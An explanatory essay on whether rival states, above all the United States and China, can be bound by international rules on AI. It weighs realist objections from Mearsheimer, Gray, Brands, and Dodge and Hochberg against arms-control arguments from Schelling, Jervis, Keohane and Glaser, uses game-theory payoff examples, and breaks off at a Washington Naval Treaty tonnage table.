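# Realist objections to international rules on AI, and whether rival states can still be bound

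## The basic ideas: anarchy, defection and binding rules

International rules on artificial intelligence (AI) are written or unwritten agreements by which states limit the AI systems they build or the purposes they use them for. Proposals range from a cap on the size of AI models to a ban on weapons that choose their own targets. All of them face the old problem that the most important states, above all the United States and China, are rivals, and no higher authority can make either keep its word.

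Realism is the family of theories in international relations that starts from this problem. Realists hold that states put security and power first because no higher authority protects them. Many conclude that great powers will not give up a technology that could decide their relative power, and that treaties prohibiting AI systems are therefore a fantasy. Their critics answer that rivals have kept rules before, while still competing, when they stood to lose more than they gained by breaking them. Most of the ideas in this dispute are much older than AI.

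### Anarchy and the security dilemma

Anarchy here means that no authority above states can enforce agreements between them. It does not mean disorder, since trade, diplomacy and long periods of peace all occur under anarchy. But when a great power breaks a treaty, only other states can respond, whereas a firm that breaks a contract can be taken to a court backed by police.

Realist thinking goes back at least to Thucydides, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations*. In his history of the war between Athens and Sparta, Athenian envoys tell the people of Melos that justice counts only between parties under equal compulsion. Twentieth-century realists disagreed about what drives conflict between states. Hans Morgenthau blamed a human lust for power. Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) gave realism its modern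 form, blamed the structure of the international system, in which states have no protector and must look after themselves, whatever their ideology or form of government. Waltz argued that this limits cooperation because a state cannot be sure what others intend and fears that a bargain will benefit the other side more than itself (the problem of relative gains).

Constructivists study how ideas shape states' interests. The best-known of them, Alexander Wendt, argued that anarchy does not have to lead to self-help, because self-help is a social institution and "anarchy is what states make of it". If he is right, rivals can learn to treat each other differently, but it is unclear how quickly, which matters when the technology moves fast.

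Anarchy can do harm even when nobody is aggressive. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) began with Rousseau's stag hunt. Each hunter would most like to share a stag, but they must work together to trap it. If one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. A hunter who doubts the others will therefore chase the rabbit first, and voicing that doubt makes the others more likely to do the same. Jervis added that states also have to worry about a rival's future aims, because leaders cannot commit their successors and a rival that is content today may not be in ten years.

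The security dilemma is that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Bars on a house's windows don't threaten the neighbours, but any navy large enough to protect Britain's shipping lanes before the First World War could also raid coasts and cut off trade. When Germany built a large fleet of its own, the British foreign secretary objected that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis thought the British were right that the German fleet was aimed at them, but that they overlooked how vulnerable their own fleet already made German colonies and trade. Similarly, a state that trains an AI model to find flaws in its own networks also acquires a tool for breaking into other people's.

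The security dilemma is more severe for states that would suffer more if a rival took advantage of them. After the Napoleonic Wars Britain, an island with stable politics, could wait until an aggressor had shown itself. Austria was surrounded by strong powers and could not wait, so it interfered in its neighbours' affairs. Jervis's more telling example is the American dispute over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the American margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, while its advocates thought catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviets got the bomb first. Both camps could have held the same theory of international politics and still disagreed about how much a lead was worth and how long the other side would have to respond. Much of the argument about AI is over the same two questions.

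### How much power is enough

Realists disagree about how much power states want. Defensive realists, led by Waltz, hold that states seek enough power to be safe and then mostly try to keep their position. Offensive realists, led by John Mearsheimer, hold that states seek as much power as they can get, because no one can know how much will be enough in the future. Mearsheimer argues that great powers ultimately aim to become the hegemon, the only great power in their system.

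The split is odd because the two sides share nearly all their premises. Both assume anarchy, states that can hurt one another, uncertainty about intentions, a wish to survive and rational leaders. In *Mearsheimer's World*, a review of Mearsheimer's main book, Glenn Snyder (2002) traced the difference to an assumption that Mearsheimer had left unstated. Mearsheimer's great powers value security far more highly than Waltz's do, so no amount of it satisfies them. Snyder also noticed that this nearly eliminates the security dilemma, because if every great power really is looking for a chance to expand, its rivals are right to fear it.

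Mearsheimer has not softened his position since. In *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (2026), he calls great-power competition endemic to the modern system of states. The magazine *India's World*, in its summary of the article, quotes him as writing that "States in anarchy have no choice but to compete". As Snyder pointed out, however, the great powers in his theory expand only when the benefits clearly exceed the risks, and otherwise they wait.

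For rules on AI, the split between defensive and offensive realists matters more than the label they share. A defensive realist can recommend a limit that leaves the state safe, and Jervis, whom Snyder counts in this camp, went on to examine at length what makes cooperation more likely. An offensive realist thinks a limit is worth keeping only until the state has a good opportunity to gain an advantage by breaking it. Reassurance, such as letting a rival inspect a laboratory, can relieve the rival's fear only if that fear is mistaken.

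### The prisoner's dilemma

In game theory, the prisoner's dilemma is the sharpest statement of the problem of broken promises. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran an experiment with the game in early 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American military research institute, and the mathematician Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both receive a token sentence. Each robber does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, they end up worse off than if both had stayed silent.

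In the AI version of this example, two rival states, A and B, replace the robbers and agree not to build some AI system. Each can keep the agreement or defect, which means breaking it, openly or in secret, to gain an advantage. The payoffs below are conventional and also appear in the teaching note *Iterated Prisoners' Dilemma*. Higher numbers are better, and A's payoff comes first.

| | B keeps the rule | B defects |
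|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the rule** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the rule, A gets 3 by keeping it too and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by keeping the rule and 1 by defecting. Defection is better for A in both cases, so A does not need to guess what B will do. B reasons in the same way, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping the rule. Neither state can do better by changing course alone, because a state that returned to the rule by itself would drop from 1 to 0. Game theorists call such an outcome a Nash equilibrium.

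If both governments sign a text but the payoffs stay the same, each still gains by breaking it. Both can end up defecting even if only one is tempted to. If B would rather share restraint than lead alone, but knows that A will defect regardless, B gets 0 by holding back and 1 by defecting, so it defects too. In this asymmetric case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, one side's sincerity is not enough to secure cooperation.

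All of this holds for a game played once. When the players expect to meet again, later punishment can outweigh the gain from cheating now. The outcome then depends on the size of the payoffs as well as their order, which is all that matters in a single round.

The payoffs in the table are also assumptions about what states want. In the stag hunt, mutual restraint is everyone's first choice, so trust would solve the problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, cheating a trusting partner pays best, so restraint requires changing the payoffs. Which game describes AI depends on what leaders believe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI much smarter than people at every mental task could plausibly cause human extinction. A government that believed this would not value building one first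 at 5, and its game would look more like the stag hunt, while a government that expected to control such a system might think 5 far too low. The prisoner's dilemma is the harder test for a rule and the case realists have in mind.

Officials can also overlook mutual restraint even when the payoffs give them no reason to. Jervis found a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum ranked three outcomes: Britain builds alone, Russia builds alone, or both build. It recommended building and never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

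### Three ways a rule can bind

A rule on AI could be "binding" in any of three senses. It binds in law when a state has accepted it as a legal obligation, usually by ratifying a treaty. It binds through incentives when breaking it would bring losses, such as retaliation or sanctions, that outweigh the gain. It binds through habit or stigma when officials and soldiers do not seriously consider breaking it, or expect disgrace for breaking it.

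A rule can bind in one of these ways without binding in the others. Before the First World War, states had outlawed poison gas only when it was released from projectiles. Germany used canisters for its first large-scale chlorine attack, at Ypres, so the attack was technically legal, as Lamberth and Scharre note in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*. When Britain, France and the Soviet Union later accepted the Geneva Protocol of 1925 against gas, they declared that it would cease to bind them if others broke it, openly tying their legal duty to the threat of retaliation in kind.

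Lamberth and Scharre conclude from cases like these that legal status seems to have little effect on whether arms control works, and that the main reason it works is fear of retaliation. They cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Their conclusion is plausible, but treaties are hard to compare fairly with other agreements because governments choose which bargains to turn into treaties, and they may choose the hard ones. The effects of habit and stigma are even harder to isolate. Prohibitions on poison are ancient and exist across cultures, though it is unclear why death by poison should be worse than many other deaths in war, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a companion study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington.

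A rule does not have to be legally binding to restrain states. States can sign a treaty, which creates legal duties, make a political commitment, which is public but has no legal force, or practise tacit restraint, in which each holds back because the other does, without a signed agreement. The Missile Technology Control Regime, under which states limit exports of certain missiles, is a political commitment, and Lamberth and Scharre count it a success. They also credit the United States and the Soviet Union with tacit restraint in deploying anti-satellite weapons during the Cold War. Writing a rule down still helps, because each side then knows what the other will treat as a violation.

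### Limits on capability and limits on use

A capability limit restricts what states may build or train, while a use limit restricts what they may do with a system they have. The ban on blinding lasers falls between the two. It forbids lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, but it sets no limit on a laser's power. The drafters defined the weapon by its intended use, so they did not have to predict how the technology would develop.

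A state gives up less under a use limit, because it keeps the technology, but it can also abandon the limit more quickly. Maritime law once required submarines to surface and give warning before they sank merchant ships. Germany tried at first to comply in the First World War, but surfacing exposed its submarines even to lightly armed merchant ships, and its restraint did not last. The submarines were already at sea, so Germany could break the rule without building anything. A state that breaks a capability limit usually has to build something first, which takes time and may leave traces.

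One proposed rule on AI would cap the training of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Developers train these systems with enormous amounts of compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that AI runs on. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California would set such a cap by counting the arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that go into training a model. Training runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, and runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. This ceiling is low, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times as many operations. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could check compliance because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which a small number of suppliers make. Algorithms improve every year, however,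 so the same compute produces more capable models. The draft would therefore restrict some research as well.

Another proposal is a ban on some autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision about each one. A ban on building a certain type is a capability limit, and a ban on using such weapons against people, or in cities, is a use limit. Lamberth and Scharre regard a prohibition on all military AI as unworkable, because AI is more like electricity than like any single weapon. They compare such a prohibition to nineteenth-century states declaring "No industrialization". They think narrower bans are possible where states agree on exactly what is forbidden and can check on one another.

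The remaining proposal is that only a human, never an AI system, should decide to launch nuclear weapons. This is a use limit, so a state could accept it and still train models of any size, or even use AI to watch for incoming missiles. The great powers have responded very differently to the three proposals, and the differences do not match how easy each proposal is to check. A training cap is easier to check than human control of launch because it concerns large buildings full of chips, while launch control concerns procedures and software deep inside a nuclear command system, which rivals are unlikely to see. But a training cap would require a leading state to give up much more.

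## The realist case that AI prohibitions will fail

Realists expect a leading state to refuse a rule like a training cap. Their argument does not depend on either Washington or Beijing being reckless. Its force comes from combining a few premises, most of which their critics also accept.

### From anarchy to refusal

Mearsheimer (1994) gave the general argument its best-known form soon after the Cold War, when Western governments hoped that international institutions would keep the peace. *The False Promise of International Institutions* defines institutions as sets of rules for how states should cooperate and compete, so an AI treaty would be one even if no agency ran it. States write these rules themselves and, because no higher authority governs them, must choose to obey them.

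Like Waltz, Mearsheimer assumed that a state can never be certain what its rivals intend, though he did not claim that most of them are malign. This uncertainty matters more in military affairs than in trade. A state that trusts the wrong trading partner loses money, but new weapons can shift the balance of power quickly, and a state that cheats may get a chance to defeat its victim decisively. Mearsheimer called this danger the "special peril of defection", a phrase he took from the political scientist Charles Lipson.

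Fear alone can lead a state to break a rule that it sincerely wants both sides to keep. Suppose, using invented numbers, that state A values mutual restraint at 3 and racing ahead alone at 2. If both sides race, A gets 1. If A holds back while state B races, A gets 0. Let q be the probability that B keeps the rule. A then expects 3q from keeping the rule and 2q + (1 − q), or q + 1, from breaking it, so A should keep it whenever q is above one half. Now suppose that AI is so powerful that being left behind is a catastrophe, worth −10. Keeping the rule is then worth 3q − 10(1 − q), and A should keep it only if q is above 11/12, or about 92 per cent. A's motives are the same in both cases, but misplaced trust now does it more harm. Few governments are that sure of what a rival does in secret.

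American officials talk as though the United States has a lot to lose by falling behind in AI. In clips played on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a podcast on China, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that the United States wants to keep its lead in AI, and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says that it "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". These remarks are weak evidence of what the government would do in a negotiation because, as the podcast's host points out, the administration also uses the idea of a race to justify building more power plants and regulating AI companies less.

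Mearsheimer said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a state's power rests on its population and wealth, and that China did not count as a great power until recently because it lacked the wealth. On this view, AI is harder to give up than most weapons. A state can scrap its battleships and keep its factories, but if it stops training larger models, it may give up both military strength and the economic growth that pays for its other weapons.

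Together, these premises imply that no great power will accept a meaningful limit on AI. Nobody would enforce the limit, neither side could be sure that the other was complying, and a state that complied alone could end up permanently poorer and weaker than its rival.

The calculation above depends mostly on the assumption that a state left behind stays behind "for good". Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* disputes that either the United States or China can achieve true dominance in the technology. If a lead in AI brings real but temporary advantages, the payoff from being left behind is nearer 0 than −10, and trusting a rival is much less risky. Not everyone who thinks in terms of power and interest recommends a race. *AI and Grand Strategy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, notes a new interest in offensive realism in the American government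 but argues that restraint, with less military spending and more attention to core economic interests, suits the AI era better.

### Institutions as a reflection of power

Mearsheimer also argued that international institutions, such as treaties and organisations, are "basically a reflection of the distribution of power in the world". In his view, the strongest states create them to keep or increase their share of power, and the rules have no independent effect on what states do. He gave the example of NATO, which helped to prevent a third world war. He argued that peace depended mainly on the balance of power between the United States and the Soviet Union, and that NATO was mainly an American tool for managing that balance.

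On the realist view, states would quarrel over who writes the rules for AI. A leading state would favour terms that preserve its lead, and its rival would recognise this. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib argues that China will not agree to slow AI development on terms that leave it permanently in second place. Salib still thinks a mutual deal is possible if the United States is prepared to apply pressure.

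Mearsheimer's position allows for more agreement between rivals than people who cite him tend to notice. He wrote that rivals as well as allies cooperate, because they can strike deals that "roughly reflect the distribution of power" and satisfy concerns about cheating, and he gave the superpowers' arms control agreements as an example. An AI treaty between the United States and China could meet both conditions. His theory would then allow for the treaty but predict that it lasts only as long as the balance of power behind it.

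Realists also have to explain why governments spend so much effort on institutions if institutions have no effect of their own. Mearsheimer attributed this effort to American policymakers' dislike of realism. Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, found it hard to reconcile such a collective delusion with the dominance of realist ideas in policy discussions.

Mearsheimer's recent work is gloomier about cooperation, though it concerns great-power rivalry in general. He argues that institutions that include the United States, China and Russia are becoming harder to run, and that Washington and Beijing are building separate "bounded orders". *The return of great power politics* (Khan, 2026) reports a lecture in Pakistan in November 2026 in which Mearsheimer said that President Trump is being nice to Xi Jinping because wars in Iran and Ukraine have overstretched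 the United States, and that tensions will rise once those wars end. If he is right, an AI agreement signed during such a lull would be weak evidence that either side would keep it afterwards.

### Gray's paradox

The strategist Colin Gray reached a harsher conclusion in *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* (1992). Gray was a realist, and the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a Virginia think tank that has published a collection of his views, describes them as driven by "philosophic realism". His argument rests on what he called the arms control paradox. According to the book's description on LibraryCat, an online library catalogue, the more motivated nations are to fight one another, the less interested they are in significant limits on their arms, so agreements are "either impossible or unimportant". Sibylle Bauer, who thinks arms control is still useful, attributes a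 similar view to "hard realists", who hold that arms control is impossible when needed and unnecessary when possible.

The paradox contains a sound observation: good relations may produce treaties more often than treaties produce good relations. Successful agreements between friendly states are therefore poor evidence that agreements restrain enemies. Anyone who cites a successful treaty as a model for AI has to show that the signatories were still dangerous to each other when they signed.

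As a general law, though, the paradox has two weaknesses. It is nearly impossible to refute, because its defenders can treat the fact that rivals signed an agreement as proof that the agreement was unimportant. It also assumes that states always become less interested in limits as hostility rises. But hostile states have more to fear from an accident or a false alarm than friendly ones, so hostility can make some limits more attractive even as it makes others unacceptable.

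Gray's followers have added a premise about who the rivals are. *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026) studies a century of American practice. In its foreword, Keith Payne, the institute's co-founder, restates the argument that arms control must fail between hostile states and adds "particularly with authoritarian opponents". *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025) relies almost entirely on this premise. Trachtenberg describes the United States as a status quo power that wants stability, and China and Russia as powers that want to displace it. He argues that their military build-ups serve that aim, so they will not agree to limit them in any meaningful way.

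That may be a correct reading of Chinese and Russian aims, but it does not follow from anarchy, and Mearsheimer would reject half of it. In the lecture that Khan reports, he called the United States "Godzilla" for interfering in the politics of every other state when it was the only great power. The difference matters for AI because if hostile aims are the obstacle to a prohibition, a change of aims in Beijing could remove it, but no change of government would remove anarchy.

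### Brands and the conditions for arms control

The historian Hal Brands argued in a 2023 newspaper column that attempts by the great powers to constrain military AI were almost certain to fail. He was writing a month after Elon Musk and other technology figures had called for a moratorium on advanced AI. Drawing on the history of arms control, he gave four reasons, each based on a contrast with the Cold War.

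Washington and Moscow could check early nuclear arms agreements by photographing missile silos and bombers from space, but satellites cannot see most military uses of AI. There were two superpowers then, and their governments firmly controlled the nuclear complexes, whereas dozens of countries now explore military AI and private companies do most of the research. Arms control took off in the 1970s because the superpowers had reached a rough stalemate and one more missile no longer mattered much. The balance in AI is still fluid enough for each side to hope for a large advantage. The superpowers had also decided to ease their rivalry on many fronts, whereas the rivalry between the United States and China has been getting worse every year.

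All four conditions can change, as Brands acknowledged. The two countries might someday conclude that cooperating is less risky than competing without limits. His reasons are strong against a general limit on military AI but weaker against a cap on the largest training runs, where inspectors would have fewer actors to watch and more visible evidence.

Brands has since moved towards saying that limits would be undesirable as well as unlikely. Amer Alnajar, reviewing a volume on AI and geopolitics that Brands edited, quotes his view that "the bedrock of stability in the AGI era is US advantage". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most mental tasks.) Someone who believes this has a reason to oppose even a treaty that China would keep. In the same book, Jacquelyn Schneider uses experiments and wargames to show that fear is far less likely than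 anger or overconfidence to lead to a pre-emptive attack. Her finding does not refute the realist argument, because refusing a treaty is a much smaller step than launching an attack, but it is a reason not to assume that frightened leaders always choose the most aggressive option.

### Dodge and Hochberg on signing and cheating

The most direct recent attack on AI treaties comes from Michaela Dodge, a researcher at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. Their paper, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), starts from Gray's view that political differences drive arms races. They argue that the United States and China have fundamentally opposed goals for the world order, and that AI is a means of gaining the power to shape it.

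Dodge and Hochberg think that China is willing to negotiate. It published a global action plan in 2025 that called for international cooperation on AI regulation, and they think that Beijing has a "strong preference" for AI arms control, for two reasons.

The more important reason is that rival states would comply unequally. In the United States and allied countries, the law generally backs treaties, so an American company would more or less have to obey an AI treaty even if officials privately regretted signing it. In China, they argue, the Communist Party would make sure that nobody obeyed. They point to trade agreements, under which they say China has enjoyed access to foreign markets while using its national power to block enforcement at home, and they see the same pattern in Germany after Versailles and in Soviet arms control. They add that a state that secretly breaks a treaty may learn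 more about the technology than a state that keeps it, in addition to gaining weapons.

The other reason is that China is behind, particularly in foundation models (the large general-purpose systems that other AI products build on) and the hardware to run them. A country that is behind gains if it can slow everyone else while it speeds up.

This second argument is stronger than they make it, because it can hold even if neither side cheats. Suppose the leader's models are at level 10 on some capability scale, the follower's are at 6, and a treaty sets a ceiling at 12. If both sides comply, the leader stops at 12, the follower catches up, and the gap of 4 disappears. A leader that wants to keep its lead would prefer to freeze each side at its current level, but Salib says China will not accept that deal. So even if both sides would comply with a treaty, they still have to agree on who gives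 up more.

The two arguments partly conflict. If China benefits from a treaty mainly because it slows the United States, China would lose that benefit as soon as the United States caught it cheating and withdrew. That gives China a reason to comply, or at least to cheat only where it is confident of hiding it. The argument that a treaty would be a one-sided disaster therefore depends on China hiding large violations for a long time.

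The account of American compliance is also incomplete. Dodge complains in a longer study that the United States has kept to the terms of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear test explosions, since the Senate rejected it. American law cannot explain this, because the United States never ratified the treaty. Some other motive, such as self-interest or a fear of setting off tests elsewhere, has kept the country from testing, and that motive could restrain other governments too. Mearsheimer draws no line between law-abiding democracies and cheating autocracies. In a talk transcribed by The Singju Post, he said that realism annoys many people in the West because it holds that democracies, authoritarian states and communist states behave in roughly the same way.

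Dodge and Hochberg come close to agreeing with him in their conclusion, where they write that "states will undermine any meaningful international regulatory framework" that restricts their ability to improve their relative standing. If that is true of all states, the United States would also undermine such a framework, rather than honestly comply while China cheats.

Dodge and Hochberg also argue that treating AI as a class of weapons is a "category error". They say a treaty can count and cap missiles, but AI is a general-purpose capability, and the real competition is over its industrial base: compute, chip factories, skilled people and energy. They disclose in a closing note that Claude 4.7, an AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument, and that the section's ideas came out of a conversation between one of them and the model. This is a reason to check the section's facts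 against original documents, but the argument should still be judged on its merits.

The argument works well against a ban on "AI" as such, but less well against a training cap, because the cap would apply to compute, one of the industrial inputs that Dodge and Hochberg list. They deny that anyone could inspect or cap computing time, yet they also recommend strict controls on chip exports to China, including chips already in circulation. To enforce those controls, officials would have to know a good deal about where the chips are, and inspectors would need much the same knowledge. Dodge and Hochberg prefer export controls to treaties because controls do not need China's cooperation, which is a separate and better argument.

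### Three predictions that do not go together

Critics who call AI treaties a fantasy often fail to distinguish three predictions: that rivals will not sign, that they will sign and cheat, and that they will sign only rules that require them to give up nothing. At most one of these can be true of any single rule, because a state cannot cheat on a treaty it has refused to sign and has no reason to cheat on a rule that requires it to give up nothing. A critic who holds all three views must therefore apply them to different rules and specify which prediction applies to which rule.

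**They will not sign.** In June 2026 Niall Ferguson, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China, and described the only constraints on either country as financial and physical (Ferguson 2026). The lack of an agreement is modest evidence that they would refuse one, since governments also fail to sign treaties they have never seriously tried to negotiate. The sweeping prediction that the two countries will not agree to any limits on AI is already false, because in 2024 their presidents agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, told PBS that this took nearly a year to negotiate, even though it was "relatively low-hanging fruit".

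A more careful critic would predict only that the great powers will refuse limits on the most capable systems. A signed numerical cap would be evidence against that prediction, and serious bargaining over the numbers would be weaker evidence against it. Realism alone does not establish even this narrower prediction, since Mearsheimer allows for deals between rivals. The critic must also assume either that a lead in AI would be decisive or at least very hard to reverse, or that China's aims rule out any balance of power Washington could accept.

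**Rivals will sign and cheat.** Realism supports the claim that any state will break a rule when it expects to gain more than it risks. The claim that China would cheat while the United States complied needs further premises about how the two political systems work. Both claims also assume that a state could hide an AI violation until it had gained something important from it.

Evidence that states are not cheating is hard to collect, because successful cheating looks like compliance from outside. Even a decade without detected violations proves little. Better evidence would be a case in which a state could have cheated and stood to gain from it but did not, as later confirmed by inspectors, defectors or opened archives. Such a case would count especially against Dodge and Hochberg if the state were authoritarian. A democracy caught secretly breaking a rule would also count against them,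 though it would fit Mearsheimer's argument.

**They will sign only what requires no sacrifice.** This objection is the closest of the three to realist theory, and probably the hardest to answer. If institutions reflect power and interest, states will agree only to what they already meant to do. The agreement on nuclear launch decisions fits this prediction if neither government was planning to hand those decisions to a machine. The year of negotiation suggests that someone had to give something up, but it could equally reflect how slowly the two governments negotiate on anything.

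Refuting this prediction would require a state to cancel a programme it had already funded, or to hold back a system its military or companies wanted. Before the signing, observers would also have to establish how much the state valued what it would give up, for instance from budgets and military requests. Otherwise the prediction has the same defect as Gray's paradox: its defenders can declare afterwards that whatever the state gave up was worthless.

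A promise can also become harder to keep after a state has signed it. Keeping humans in charge of nuclear launches is easy while commanders distrust machines. But if AI systems came to judge an incoming attack faster and more accurately than any officer could, a government that kept its promise would give up an important military advantage.

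## The reply that rules redirect competition without ending it

Many defenders of arms control accept most of what realists say about rivalry. They expect a treaty to change what the United States and China compete over, not to make them trust each other or stop either from seeking an advantage. They also think some kinds of competition are far more dangerous than others.

### Common interests between enemies

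The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin gave this view its classic form in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They defined arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies who recognise common interests. *The Future of Arms Control*, an article from the same year, lists those interests as a lower chance of war, less destruction if war comes, and lower costs and risks in preparing for it. The article does not include smaller arsenals in the list and says arms control might not produce them.

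As the Cold War was ending, Jervis explained in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* what had been new about Schelling and Halperin's work. Even hardened cold warriors accepted that the superpowers could negotiate about some things, but Schelling and Halperin claimed that the two sides had strong reasons to cooperate on weapons, where most people thought their interests clashed most. They worried most about what Schelling called "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack". If striking first gives a large advantage and both sides think war is likely, a peaceful state may attack because it expects to be attacked if it waits.

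This reasoning led a few American analysts to argue around 1960 that both countries would be safer if the Soviet Union protected its missiles against American attack, as Jervis recorded in 1978. A missile that can survive an attack does not have to be fired at the first alarm. But the United States would lose some of its power to coerce the Soviet Union. Gray thought this loss too great, because the United States had promised to defend Western Europe and needed a believable threat to use nuclear weapons first. Jervis replied that any war in Europe could get out of control, and that the fear of this would deter the Soviet Union even if its missiles were safe.

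### Cooperation from realist premises

Oye (1985) pointed out in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* that the same anarchy has produced both arms races and arms control. Anarchy is constant, so it cannot explain why states cooperate at some times and not at others.

Jervis argued that much depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If defence is easier and the weapons can be told apart, states can protect themselves without alarming anyone. If attack is easier and the weapons look the same, even a state that wants only to keep what it has will behave like an aggressor. Europe before 1914 came close to this second case. An obvious remedy is a treaty banning the weapons most useful for attack, but Jervis admitted that such treaties were rare. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga thought the distinction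 hopeless, since a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". AI models that find flaws in software are a good example of this problem.

In *After Hegemony* (1984), Robert Keohane asked why international rules on trade and money might survive the decline of the American dominance that had helped to create them. He argued that a regime, meaning the rules, procedures and bodies that govern one area of relations between states, is hard to build and useful to keep. He drew on the economics of markets with poor information. Buyers who cannot tell a sound used car from a bad one offer low prices, so owners of sound cars stop selling, and deals that would have suited both sides never happen. Similarly, a state that means to keep an agreement has trouble proving it. A regime defines what counts as cheating, builds up a record of who has complied and brings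 the same officials together repeatedly, which makes each new agreement easier to reach. Most of Keohane's evidence came from economic relations. Information matters even more in military affairs, but states also work harder to hide it.

In "Realists as Optimists" (1994/95), Charles Glaser accepted the realist premises of anarchy, self-help and uncertainty about motives, but argued that they do not generally favour competition over cooperation in security. Realists emphasise the risk that a rival will cheat on a treaty, but refusing the treaty can lead to an arms race, which the state might lose. Cooperation is therefore a form of self-help when the arms race would be riskier than the treaty.

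In the earlier invented example, State A valued mutual restraint at 3, racing ahead alone at 2, a race between the two at 1 and being left behind at −10, so it had to be about 92 per cent sure that its rival B would keep the rule before keeping it too. But one side loses a race, and if A has an even chance of winning, the race is worth half of 2 plus half of −10, or −4. Keeping the rule is still worth 3q − 10(1 − q), where q is the probability that B keeps it, but breaking it is now worth 2q − 4(1 − q). A should now keep the rule if q is above 6/7, or about 86 per cent.

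Suppose also that A would notice B's cheating soon enough to join the race late, with a 40 per cent chance of winning. A's loss from being cheated then falls from 10 to 5.2, and the confidence it needs in B falls to about 55 per cent. Most of this improvement comes from early warning, since AI is just as decisive as before. But if A has no early warning and thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of winning the race, it again needs to be more than 91 per cent sure of B. Glaser's argument is therefore least persuasive to a government that expects to win, and many American officials expect the United States to win.

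Mearsheimer (2011), in *Realists as Idealists*, rejected the theory that Glaser later built on this article. Glaser describes how rational states should behave but concedes that real ones often behave recklessly. The first states to take his advice would therefore have reckless neighbours, and could not count on deterring them or on allies arriving in time. Mearsheimer thought these states would do better to gain as large a lead as they could, and that preventive war "should be a serious option" against some rising powers. He added that Glaser did not explain how leaders around the world would all change their minds.

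A treaty removes part of this first-mover problem, because both sides accept the limit together and either can leave if the other cheats. Mearsheimer was also taking Glaser's view of history as given. In a footnote he says that where defensive realists see recklessness, he often sees strategic calculation, and calculating rivals are the most likely to respond to incentives. *The emergence of cooperation*, a study of how the idea of nuclear arms control spread, credits much of the change in leaders' thinking to a community of American experts whose theories became a shared international practice.

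### How a rule redirects a rivalry

At its simplest, a rule can end a form of competition that costs both sides more than it is worth. If two navies match each other's battleships one for one, both pay and the balance between them stays the same. By stopping together, they save that money without either falling behind, even if they then spend it on submarines.

A rule can also fix a line that both sides recognise. Jervis observed that rivers and mountain ranges are natural places for bargainers to settle on a border. A 35,000-ton limit on battleships works similarly. A mere promise to keep fleets modest would leave each government guessing what the other intended by its next ship. The drawback of a clear limit is that a state can go right up to it.

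Rules also supply information, which matters because military planners prepare for the worst. Suppose a rival has 200 missiles, but intelligence officers know only that it has between 100 and 600. Cautious planners will prepare for 600, and the rival will respond to those preparations. If both states accept a cap of 250 and allow each other to count, the planners can prepare for 250 instead of 600. Jervis thought inspection was useful because it gives warning, even though it cannot reveal a rival's future intentions. He also favoured dividing a large bargain into small steps, so that neither side could lose much at any one step.

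Finally, states move effort into whatever the rule permits. This can be the reason a state agrees to sign, although critics see it as a flaw in the agreement. Weapons that the rule still permits protect a state if the rule fails, and they reduce what it would lose if its rival cheated.

### Battleships, cruisers and aircraft carriers

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning or building expensive new battleships. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 they capped their capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers, and agreed to build almost no new ones for ten years. France and Italy accepted lower caps.

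| Limit on total tonnage | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 |
| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 |
| Cruisers, destroyers, submarines | none | none | none |

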